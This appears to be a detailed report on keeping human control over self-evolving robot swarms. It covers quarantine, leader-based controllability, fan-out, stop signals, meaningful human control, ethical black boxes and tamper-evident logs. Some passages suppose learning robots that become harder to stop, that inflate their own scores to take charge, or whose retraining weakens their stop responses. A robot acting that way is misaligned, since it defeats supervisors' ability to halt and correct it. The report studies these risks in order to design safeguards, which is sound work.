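Quarantining a suspect robot means either stopping it or letting it work while the others ignore what it sends. However, most quarantined robots might be healthy. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of 200 robots at any moment and one robot really is faulty, about four of the five robots in quarantine are healthy. In a learning swarm, these would often be the ones that had just learned something new. Quarantining a robot also removes its radio links, which weakens the network that W-MSR depends on.

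Engineers could instead quarantine the lesson by making each robot use it for some time before passing it on. Suppose every robot with the lesson passes it to two others a day. The table shows roughly how many of the 200 robots have the lesson if each can share it the day after receiving it, and if each must wait four days.

| Days since the first robot learned it | Sharing after one day | Sharing after four days |
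|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | All 200 | 5 |
| 10 | All 200 | 39 |
| 14 | All 200 | All 200 |

If the lesson has a defect that shows up on the third day, the wait confines it to one robot. If the defect takes ten days to appear, 39 robots have it by then instead of 200. The wait also means that a good lesson takes 14 days instead of five to reach every robot.

Provenance checks use a signed label on each lesson that records which robot produced it, from what experience and with which controller version. If that robot turns out to be faulty, the others can find and delete everything that came from it. The signature proves where a lesson came from but not that it is true, since an honest robot with a dirty camera would also sign its mistaken lessons.

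Deletion also works much better for some kinds of learning than for others. A robot can remove a written memory entry, but Lin and colleagues note that it cannot precisely undo changes to a model's weights. It would have to return to a version saved before the bad lesson and lose whatever good it had learned since. In embodied evolution, the labels become unwieldy because a controller with two parents in each generation can have 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. If robots accept only lessons with a short, traceable history, they give up much of the mixing that makes this kind of evolution work.

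A third option is to limit which robots share lessons with each other. If the 200 robots form four groups of 50 that share lessons only within the group, a defect can spread directly to at most 50 robots. Each group then has to make every discovery itself or wait for engineers to test and release another group's lesson.

Unlike the other measures, dividing the robots into four separate groups lets a supervisor notice when a whole group drifts, even though no robot stands out within it. The supervisor can compare that group with the other three, which still behave as before. The comparison fails if all four groups drift for the same reason, such as a scoring rule that rewards speed in every group.

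## How people direct, supervise and stop a swarm

A supervisor who notices that a group of robots has drifted still has to bring it back. Control theorists call a system controllable if, according to its equations, some input can drive it from any state to any other. Effective human control also requires the supervisor to find the right input in time and see whether it worked.

### Steering a swarm through one robot

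Suppose a supervisor drives one robot, the leader, and every other robot moves towards its neighbours, faster the further away they are. Three robots are spread along an aisle with the leader in the middle, and each follower is in contact only with the leader. If u is the leader's position and x₁ and x₂ are those of the followers, then

dx₁/dt = u − x₁

dx₂/dt = u − x₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

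d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)

The gap between the followers shrinks at the same rate wherever the supervisor drives the leader, so she can't steer them apart.

Now put the leader at one end. Follower 1 is in contact with the leader and with follower 2, which is in contact only with follower 1:

dx₁/dt = (u − x₁) + (x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The leader now moves follower 1 directly and follower 2 with a delay, which is enough to place them separately.

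The standard test uses the equations in the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu. B is the leader's direct effect on the two followers, and AB is the effect the followers pass on through their own motion. The rank is the number of independent directions among B and AB.

| Position of the leader | B | AB | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| End | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 2 |

With two followers, the system is controllable only if the rank of its controllability matrix is 2. In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) proved more generally that a swarm with one leader is uncontrollable if some followers could trade places without changing the network or its links to the leader. This symmetry makes any ring of robots with one leader uncontrollable. They also found an uncontrollable network that has no such symmetry.

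More communication links can increase the number of robots a supervisor has to drive. If every robot is in contact with every other, a supervisor who wants to place them independently must drive all but one of them as leaders. Five fully connected robots have just enough links to ignore one bad neighbour under the W-MSR rule, but she would have to drive four of them. She can still gather them, because in any connected network of this kind the followers eventually join a leader that stands still.

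These results assume that the links never change and that all followers respond in the same way. Suppose the two outer robots keep learning until follower 1 responds at a rate of 1 per second and follower 2 at 1.1. The rank rises to 2 even with the leader in the middle, so the swarm becomes formally controllable. In principle, the supervisor can now move follower 2 forward by 1 metre in two seconds and leave follower 1 where it started. The supervisor could do this by making the leader jump 43 metres back, wait a second, jump to a point 16 metres ahead of the start and wait another second. Both followers would move back more than 25 metres and then return.

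The theory allows this because it sets no limit on how the leader moves. The manoeuvre also depends on knowing both rates. If follower 2 has since learned a rate of 1.2, it ends up 2 metres ahead instead of 1. Learning has made the swarm controllable in theory but left the supervisor without the accurate model needed to control it.

A related property, structural controllability, requires only that some choice of link strengths would make the system controllable. In *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Simultaneous Failure*, Rahimian and Aghdam study when this property survives the loss of both links and robots. Such analysis can help engineers design a network, but it doesn't give a supervisor the robots' current link strengths.

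### Ways of giving orders

Controlling robots one at a time does not work for large swarms. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites research in which people's performance dropped once they individually controlled more than six or seven objects. Most methods therefore let a person direct a group and leave the details to the robots. The last column of the table is inferred, because the studies behind these methods used robots that did not change themselves.

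| Method | What the person decides | What the robots work out | How self-change could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The path of one robot | How to follow it | Followers learn to respond at different rates |
| Goal | A heading or destination | Routes and spacing | Robots learn routes that the person would not have chosen |
| Boundary | Where robots may not go, or how many may enter | Everything inside the boundary | A retrained network misjudges where the boundary is |
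| Play | A named group manoeuvre and its location | Who does what | The same name comes to stand for different behaviour |
| Temporary hierarchy | The program for whichever robot is in charge | Which robot is in charge, and who reports to it | A robot that overrates itself takes charge |

A boundary needs the least attention because it keeps working while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. The six passes for the aisle by the fire door are an example. But a boundary only rules things out, so she needs another method to get work done.

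The most thorough trial of plays took place in OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's system. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and could order a play, which the team called a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building. The commander could name the vehicles, name a group or let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. Before each mission, the team also combined tactics into a plan, and the commander could start its stages one by one. In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams compared the role to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

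Temporary hierarchies make a swarm easier to program without making it depend on one permanent leader. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024), every robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two robots meet, each tries to recruit the other, and the one whose group has the higher quality score wins. The loser becomes the winner's "child" and brings along any robots below it. Children send sensor information up the hierarchy, and parents send movement instructions down. A programmer can then write instructions for the whole group as if it were a single robot.

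Zhu and colleagues tested this on fixed controllers in four kinds of mission, with eight real drones and ground robots and with up to 65 simulated ones, and all the missions succeeded. In one, robots looked for a gap in a wall, and the robot that found the widest gap raised its own score and became the brain. Forming a single group worked reliably with up to 125 simulated robots, but about a fifth of the attempts with 220 to 250 robots did not finish in time.

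No person gave orders during these runs, and Zhu and colleagues list learning during a mission as future work. If robots that learn could also revise the score, one that had learned to exaggerate the width of gaps could end up in charge of all the others. It would be safer to calculate the score in a part of the software that updates cannot change.

### When waiting improves the result

A supervisor who corrects a swarm as soon as she sees it responding badly can make things worse if the robots are still settling. Suppose the robots turn to each new heading with errors of about 40 degrees, and each round of averaging with their neighbours halves the errors. After three rounds, the errors are down to 5 degrees. If she sends a new heading after every round, the errors return to 40 degrees each time and never fall below 20.

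Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while, and *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* defines it formally. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) looked for this benefit in an experiment with 21 people. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together was important. Each robot misread each new heading by a random amount, and the robots then averaged their headings every two seconds.

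Everyone did the task three times: without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait, and the swarm held together better, but people found fewer targets. With the predictive display, they gave nearly as few commands as with the plain delay, and the number of targets they found was not significantly different from the number without delay. Walker and colleagues see considerable support for neglect benevolence in these results. The support is indirect, because nobody compared patient and impatient supervisors who had the same information.

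*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) later tested how well people time a command to redirect a swarm from one formation to another. Giving the command as early as possible is not always best in this task. People learned to give it close to the best moment, and displays that showed how far the robots had agreed could help them.

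In a self-evolving swarm, a supervisor's sense of how long to wait could go out of date. If an update makes the robots copy their neighbours less readily, so that each round removes only a quarter of the error, three rounds leave an error of 17 degrees instead of 5. A supervisor who has learned to wait three rounds would then act too early. A display of how much the robots currently disagree would be more useful to her than a fixed waiting time.

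### How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots that one person can handle is known as fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimate it as

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends on that robot. If an instruction takes one minute and keeps a robot busy for ten, one person can handle ten robots.

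Interaction time includes noticing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the instruction. It therefore tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long simulated robots could run unattended, but this overestimated how long people left them alone, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or did not trust a robot to solve a problem. People might well watch a robot more closely after an update, which would lower the fan-out even if the update was good.

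Robots also have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, include this in the estimate:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. If each robot has nine minutes of neglect time, needs one minute of interaction and never waits for help, one operator can manage ten robots. If each robot waits two minutes for help, that number drops to four.

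In simulations of drone missions, waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Even with a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, waiting lowered the prediction by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time.

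These formulas treat robots as independent, but in a swarm one order can direct 50 robots, and a traffic jam can leave 50 needing help at once. Field measurements are therefore more informative than fan-out alone.

Adams and colleagues measured swarm commanders' workload at the last OFFSET exercise, in Kentucky in November 2021. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. A value of 60 or more counted as overload.

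| Period | Estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| Visitors' day, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| Visitors' day, remaining time | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| Shift with radio failures and high wind | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

On visitors' day, the team had 91 physical vehicles ready and wanted as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them took part. The longest unbroken overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, during the shift with radio failures, when the commander was trying to get the system working again.

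Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 varied robots. The evidence supports this for expert commanders with a good deal of help. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other people watched for danger in the field, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. Stress also seems to have raised some of the workload estimates. A moderate workload doesn't prove good supervision either, because a commander who misses a problem may feel no strain.

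The swarm was also fixed, and it operated in a closed training area. AERoS sets a far more cautious limit of 20 robots per trained person, but for a very different setting, a cloakroom full of visitors.

### Launching a swarm and supervising its decisions

Starting a large swarm can take little effort. On visitors' day, the commander launched a plan with eight tactics within seconds. One commander described using such plans as "fairly low workload", though the start was tense because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The work became hard when vehicles blocked each other or the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, and the commander had to pick them one by one.

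The number of robots in a demonstration can therefore be misleading. In one of the last OFFSET shifts, the team had 140 physical and 50 virtual vehicles, and its two commanders deployed 110 of the 190. A truthful description of the shift could use any of these numbers. To compare that shift with a claim that one person controls hundreds of drones, a reader would need to know how many of those drones were physical, how many moved at once, who else was helping and what the person decided after take-off.

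The Orlando light show is an extreme case of launching a swarm without much supervision. Once the drones were in the air, the pilot could do little except pause the show or let it run.

The two learning fleets demonstrated in 2026 are at the other extreme, because people marked or corrected the robots' attempts. This is closer to supervising decisions, but it takes much more attention. Suppose each of 200 warehouse robots finishes a job every five minutes and a person needs ten seconds to mark it. Marking the 2,400 jobs finished each hour would take almost seven hours of work, so the warehouse would need seven full-time markers. Marking only a sample would take less time, but rare mistakes could then go unmarked for weeks.

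Neither OFFSET nor the learning fleets show how many self-evolving robots one person can supervise. The OFFSET commanders directed many robots whose software they knew well, while the operators of the learning fleets helped train robots that shared a model from one source. A supervisor of the warehouse swarm would have to direct and help train many robots whose controllers differ from one another.

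### Stopping all of them

A stop order works only on the robots that receive it. If each of 200 robots has a 99% chance of receiving one radio message, two robots miss it on average, and the chance that all 200 stop is only

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

Sending the order three times would raise this to 99.98% if the losses were independent. They often aren't, because a robot behind a steel shelf may miss all three. In Orlando, two drones missed a correction. A supervisor therefore needs a confirmation from every robot and a list of those that have not replied.

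A safer design lets each robot drive only if it has received a valid signal within, say, the last two seconds. The supervisor stops the swarm by ending the signal, and robots that have lost contact stop too. A robot driving at 1 metre per second that needs half a metre to brake would travel at most 2.5 metres after its last signal. However, every radio failure also stops the work.

Being able to stop a swarm conflicts with the resilience that designers usually want. When Zhu and colleagues cut all communication for 30 seconds among 65 simulated robots, the group re-formed every time and continued its mission, leaving at most three robots behind. If the robot acting as the brain fails, another immediately replaces it and pursues the same goals. This works well for search and rescue, but if a supervisor shut down the brain to end a mission, another robot would take over and continue it. A stop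 signal would have to reach every robot and override the hierarchy's decisions.

Communication delays let a robot travel further before a stop order reaches it. The robots in the experiment by Walker and colleagues moved at half a metre per second. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, a robot could be 10 metres from where the operator saw it when sending the order by the time the order arrived.

OFFSET shows what can happen when the supervisor cannot see where the swarm is. During the windy shift, the commander launched a plan at 13:31 without receiving the vehicles' positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older type began to fall from the sky, probably because of the wind. Teammates asked the commander to bring the others back, but the commander could not give any orders until the position data returned, and began recalling that type of drone only at 13:37. The other commander said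 "We were flying blind" about a different occasion, when the positions were at least half a minute out of date. A recall order should therefore not depend on the data link that carries the vehicles' positions.

For aircraft, "stop" can mean several things. A drone with rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts, which was 10 to 20 minutes for the OFFSET drones. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. Ordering every aircraft home creates a queue. If a landing area can take one drone every five seconds, 100 drones need more than eight minutes to land, and any without enough charge to wait have to land elsewhere. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what each machine should do in each situation, whether that is hovering, landing on the spot, returning or finishing its path.

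Ground robots have a milder version of the problem. If all 200 robots in a warehouse freeze during a fire alarm, some may block the fire door. They would need one order to halt at once in an accident and another to clear the exits before stopping in an evacuation.

### Stopping robots that have since changed

A stop function may no longer work after a month of updates. If the learned controller carries out the stop order, retraining can weaken its response, as self-training weakened some software agents' refusals. The order should instead go to a separate circuit that cuts power to the wheels or applies the brakes, and engineers should test the stop function after any update that could affect it.

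Learning could also favour robots that are harder to stop. Suppose robots evolve their controllers on board and are scored on deliveries per hour. Each stop lowers the score of the robots that obey it. A robot whose routes happen to pass through areas with poor reception misses some stops, delivers more and passes on its controller more often. This can happen without any robot representing the stop button or having a goal about it. Leaving stopped time out of the score would remove much of the advantage, and the expiring permission would remove the rest, because robots with poor reception would then stop more often.

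A robot that has stopped moving can still train on its stored experience or receive lessons by radio. The supervisor in the warehouse therefore needs separate commands to stop movement, learning and sharing. Otherwise she might halt the robots because of a dangerous habit, spend an hour investigating, and restart robots that have changed since she examined them.

The supervisor also needs a plan for restarting the swarm. Returning all 200 robots to one version that engineers have tested on robots working together avoids an untested mix of versions, but it discards everything the robots have learned since. Restarting a few robots in a closed-off aisle first would let her check whether the fault is still there before she restarts the rest.

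### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A person can give orders and press a stop button and still have little real control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) address this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
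- **Tracing:** people can trace the outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

On this account, a person need not approve every action, and a person who does approve every action may still lack meaningful control.

The supervisor sent the robots out of the side aisle to keep the fire door accessible. If a temporary exit opened elsewhere, a swarm that tracked this reason would keep clear of it too, but one that had only stored the aisle's coordinates would not. A swarm that gradually drifted back into the aisle would no longer be tracking her reason at all.

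During one of the first OFFSET shifts that mixed real and virtual drones, a commander was told to launch only virtual ones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. The software that normally assigned vehicles chose from both kinds and did not account for this risk, so the commander had to select vehicles by hand. The commander later named this as one of the times the workload was too high.

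Tracing a swarm's actions to the person who ordered them can fail for ordinary reasons. When two OFFSET commanders shared the swarm, the log did not record which of them had given which order, because nobody had designed the system for two. One commander also found it hard to tell whose orders had caused events near the boundary between their areas.

### Testing the two conditions on the approval of updates

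Suppose a supervisor has to approve every update in the warehouse. She receives separate reports on new controllers for robots A and B. Each controller stays within the collision limit as long as the other robot keeps its old one. She approves both, and the two new controllers together exceed the limit.

The approval process failed the tracking condition. Her reason was to keep collisions below the limit, but the process responded to each update separately rather than to their combined effect. Tracing leads to her signature, but nothing in the reports could have warned her. The engineers who designed the reports are better candidates for responsibility, provided they understood that updates could interact. If nobody could have understood this, the tracing condition fails too.

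Human approval can become a formality when there is too much to approve. With 200 robots and one update per robot per day, the supervisor has 200 decisions to make each day. At five minutes each, they take 16 hours and 40 minutes. If she has only one hour, she has 18 seconds for each. And if only one update in 200 is dangerous, she would be right 99.5% of the time by approving everything, so she gets little practice at refusing. Cummings and Mitchell list complacency and biased decisions among the known drawbacks of even partial automation.

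Hiring more people solves only part of the problem. One person could review about 67 updates in an eight-hour day while staying below the 70% mark, so the warehouse would need three reviewers. But if each reviewer sees only a third of the updates, they are less likely to notice when two updates conflict.

Engineers could test how well a human reviewer catches faulty updates by planting some with known faults among the real ones and counting how many she rejects. If she catches only 6 of 20, her approval should carry little weight in the safety case. Even catching all 20 would show only that she probably misses fewer than about one in seven faults of that kind.

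People could also approve ranges and rules instead of individual updates. For example, they might let robots change their routes freely but their braking distance only within a tested range. Software would enforce the rule, and a supervisor would see only the exceptions. This fits the account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven better than 200 signatures a day, because a few people can understand the rule and answer for it. But they might approve a range without understanding everything it permits. The rule above, for instance, would have allowed the changes made by the robots that blocked the fire door, since they had changed only their routes.

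A third possibility is to limit the number of updates to what people can review. If the supervisor can examine 20 updates a day with care, each of the 200 robots may propose one every ten days. She could instead spend the same effort on 20 lessons that many robots would share, but any mistake she missed would then affect more robots. Either way, the owner has to accept that the swarm learns more slowly than its hardware allows. If competitors let their robots update every night, the pressure to shorten each review would probably grow.

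## Records and explanations of what changed and why

If a harmful update gets past the reviewers, someone has to find it. After a collision, an investigator would need to know which controller each robot was running and where that controller came from. They would also need to know what the robots sensed, which messages they received, what they did, and who approved the last change. One release number identifies the controller on every robot in an ordinary fleet, but the warehouse swarm may have 200 different controllers, many of them copied from one another.

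### Tracing one collision

Suppose that on 12 March, robot 41 hits a trolley that a worker has just left at crossing 6. The table combines two invented entries, one from the robot's update log and one from its driving log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | 41-309, in use since 3 March |
| Previous controller | 41-308, still in storage |
| Parent | 12-274, received by radio from robot 12 on 2 March |
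| Change | Starts braking 0.6 metres from an obstacle instead of 0.9 |
| Reason for the change | Expected to save 25 minutes a week |
| Test | 3,000 simulated stops without a collision, assuming the brakes slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared |
| Approval | Automatic under rule 7, which permits braking distances from 0.5 to 1 metre; the safety manager signed rule 7 on 10 January |
| Received | "Crossing 6 clear", from robot 87, at 14:32:04 |
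| Sensed | Obstacle 0.6 metres ahead at 14:32:07.0 |
| Did | Braked fully from 1 metre per second; hit the obstacle at 0.4 metres per second at 14:32:07.9 |

The last two rows show that the brakes were weak, slowing the robot at only 0.7 metres per second squared, so it needed 71 centimetres to stop. With its previous controller, it would have stopped 19 centimetres short of the trolley. The safety filter also assumed good brakes, so it did not make the robot brake sooner.

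The parent field leads to robot 12, whose log shows that the workshop fitted it with new brakes on 20 February. Robot 12 then learned to brake later, which was safe because it could now stop in half a metre. Robot 41 copied the braking distance but did not have the new brakes. Robot 87's message was also correct when sent, because the worker pushed the trolley into the crossing a second later.

An engineer who had only robot 41's log might have restored the old controller, repaired the brakes and stopped investigating. Using the parent field, the engineer can search for every other robot whose controller descends from 12-274 and check its brakes before it hits something.

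### What the ethical black box records

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) pointed out that researchers still had to settle which data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answered some of these questions in a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people.

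The recorder only receives data, so it cannot affect how the robot drives. Each entry has a date and time and can include motor commands, sensor readings, camera images and instructions from users. It can also include a code for the robot's decision and a reason. In one sample entry, a wheeled robot turns left, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected".

The draft would have been of limited use for robot 41. It suggests recording motor and sensor values every two seconds, but the braking lasted less than one second and could have fallen between two entries. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The draft has no field for a parent controller, messages from other robots or the person who approved a change. A version number is optional and is stored in a single record for the whole robot, so the recorder would not keep a history of versions. However, manufacturers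 may define extra fields and could use them for this missing information.

### Levels of transparency

The standards body IEEE published a general standard, IEEE 7001, in March 2022 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). The draft rated transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, each with their own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021, *IEEE P7001*). The table gives the draft's levels for accident investigators. Each level includes the ones before it.

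| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | What it would add after robot 41's collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings that investigators can play back | The trolley entering the crossing |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The late braking and the weak brakes |
| 3 | A log in an existing standard format, with high-level decisions | The decision to brake |
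| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Obstacle 0.6 metres ahead" |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A timeline of the collision |

None of the levels requires a record of where a controller came from, so even a level 5 log may not be enough to trace one back to robot 12. The requirements for safety certifiers are closer to what is needed, because their higher levels include the origin of a learning system's training data. A robot that copies its neighbour's controller would have to record the origin of the neighbour's data too.

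A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a buyer learns little from being told only that a swarm complies. In one worked example, a hospital vacuum cleaner needs only level 3 for accident investigators, partly because it does not learn. By the same reasoning, self-evolving robots would need level 4 or 5.

### Governing a swarm in use

In their 2025 framework for real swarms, Winfield and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked on accident investigation specifically for swarms. They recommend recording what each robot does, how the robots are distributed and every intervention by the operators. Their list does not include updates, which a self-evolving swarm would also need to record.

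The framework also calls for a governance board that includes representatives of the people affected, the leader of the operating team and at least one independent expert. The board could inspect the logs directly and order changes to how the swarm operates. After a serious accident, it would appoint independent investigators to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. The operators would have to carry out the recommendations before putting the swarm back to work.

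At first the board would watch the swarm closely. This probation would end once unexpected behaviour became rare enough, and would resume after a serious accident. But a self-evolving swarm could complete its probation with one set of controllers and be running another a month later, so a major update should probably restart the probation too.

### What to keep

Suppose 100 robots each write 1 kilobyte of data ten times a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so they produce

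100 × 1 kB × 10 × 86,400 = 86.4 GB per day

At the same rate, the 200 warehouse robots would produce about 63 terabytes a year. Images would add much more. If each of the 100 robots also saved a 307-kilobyte image every ten seconds, an example used in the draft black box standard, the images would add 265 gigabytes a day.

A small controller with 10,000 numbers needs about 40 kilobytes of storage, so a year of nightly updates on 200 robots would fit into 3 gigabytes. Engineers could keep every version of such a controller, with its parent, tests and approval, for as long as any of its descendants is in use. A network with a billion numbers needs about 2 gigabytes or more, so for large models they might have to store only the differences between versions.

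Engineers could delete driving data sooner, unless the law requires them to keep it longer. They might keep all of it for a week and after that only the minutes around collisions, near misses and interventions by the safety filter. Slow drift can occur without any of these events, so they would also need to keep a regular sample. Keeping one minute in every hour would reduce the 86.4 gigabytes to 1.4.

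Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records. For courier robots, Winfield and colleagues recommend deleting images as soon as possible after processing. The warehouse could delete the images and keep only the positions of obstacles, but an investigator then couldn't tell whether a robot had misread an image.

### Clocks, lost robots and altered logs

Logs from different robots are hard to combine if their clocks differ, and the difference can make a true report look false. Suppose robot 87's log shows that it sent "crossing 6 clear" at 14:32:09, a second after the collision, but robot 41 received the message at 14:32:04 by its own clock. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so robot 87's clock must be at least five seconds ahead of robot 41's. If an earlier message left robot 41 at 14:31:50 by its own clock and reached robot 87 at 14:31:56 by robot 87's clock, the difference is at most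 six seconds. Investigators can line up the logs this way if robots record when they send and receive every message.

The black box draft specifies that the recorder log the robot's clock as well as its own, in case they differ. The order of the entries is also worth preserving, because timestamps can be wrong. In the sample log in Winfield and colleagues' draft, a "Run" command is timestamped almost 11 seconds before the entry above it, presumably because of a copying mistake.

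A robot that catches fire may lose its log. Update records are small, so a robot could wait to use a new controller until two other robots confirmed that they had a copy of the record. Copying all the driving data from 200 robots would take 16 megabits per second, probably too much for short-range radio. But after a hard impact, a robot could try to send its last ten seconds of data, only 100 kilobytes.

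Someone may also alter a log on purpose. The checksum in the black box draft detects accidental damage, but a person who changes an entry can simply calculate a new checksum. A hash chain makes this harder. Each entry gets a fingerprint

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

where H is a function that makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result. Changing one old entry changes every later fingerprint. A robot could still recalculate the whole chain, so it has to sign its latest fingerprint from time to time and give it to its neighbours, who would then notice the mismatch.

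*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system of this kind for computer networks. Each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives, which other computers check. If a fault affects a correct computer, the system eventually detects the fault and links it to a faulty computer with irrefutable evidence. A correct computer can always disprove a false accusation. The researchers applied the system to a network filesystem, a peer-to-peer system and a multicast system, but not to robots. Unlike the blockchain swarms, PeerReview does not need a single record that every member shares.

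The checkers compare a computer's behaviour with a reference version of its program. For self-evolving robots, that reference would change with every update, so the checkers would need the exact controller in use at the time. In the trolley case, they would find nothing wrong, because robots 12, 41 and 87 all followed their programs and their logs were accurate.

### A record is not an explanation

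The log records that robot 41 braked at 0.6 metres. It braked there because it had copied a braking distance from a robot with better brakes. No log entry contains this explanation, so a person or a program has to put it together.

Level 3 of the IEEE draft requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" for ordinary users. Robot 41 might answer that it braked because of an obstacle, which would be true but unhelpful. The IEEE account warns that system-generated explanations are interpretations and can introduce bias or errors. It also cites a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. Investigators should therefore have the raw record as well.

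Some controllers are much easier to explain than others. *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go* (Robohub, 2019) reports that people can query and improve behaviour trees like those in the 2019 onboard evolution experiment. If robot 41 used a behaviour tree, an engineer could compare versions 308 and 309 and see that a value had changed from 0.9 to 0.6. In a neural network, the same update might change thousands of numbers slightly, so the engineer would have to run both versions on the same recorded approaches and measure where they start to brake.

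Readable controllers don't make the swarm readable, because no robot in the fire-door jam would have a rule about blocking the side aisle.

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm xSwarm experts perspective*, by Naiseh and colleagues, found few studies on explainability in swarm robotics. The paper surveyed 26 swarm experts about what explanations of swarms should cover and why they are hard to produce. Its respondents were specialists, so it does not show which explanations help an operator.

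According to *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, detailed explanations of what several drones are doing tend to overload people and harm their understanding. A supervisor of 200 robots would probably do better with one sentence about the swarm, such as "31 robots now avoid the main aisle at ten", and the option to look up individual robots.

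### Removing one update and running it again

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) criticise the common practice of explaining software agents' failures by reading finished logs and labelling the mistakes. These labels cannot be used to distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time, so a plausible explanation can be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause and let it run again.

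For robot 41, engineers would load the positions, speeds and brake wear from just before the collision into a simulator. They would run the scene once with controller 41-309, to check that the collision happens again, and once with 41-308. If the robot stops in time with 41-308, the update to 41-309 was a cause. The two controllers differ by only one update, unlike those in the comparison by Das and colleagues.

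The restored state has to be complete, which is difficult to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a software task in which tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The final score was the same even when the copies differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

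Robots that use random numbers would have to log them as well. Wheel slip and radio noise can't be reproduced exactly, so engineers would need to compare how often the robots collide over many runs with and without the update. If the simulator underestimates crowding, as in the cloakroom trials, engineers could clear an update that did cause a jam.

Updates are harder to remove once other robots have inherited them. Removing robot 41's last update is simple because its previous controller is in storage. But robot 41 also inherited an update from robot 12, and removing that update on robot 12 requires guessing what robot 41 would have adopted instead and what the other robots would have learned over the following days.

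### How well software finds the culprit

With 200 robots, investigators would want a program that narrows the search. The research on such programs concerns teams of software agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such teams for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Three experts took 84 hours to mark the agent and step responsible for 184 failures, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. When language models did the same job, the best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

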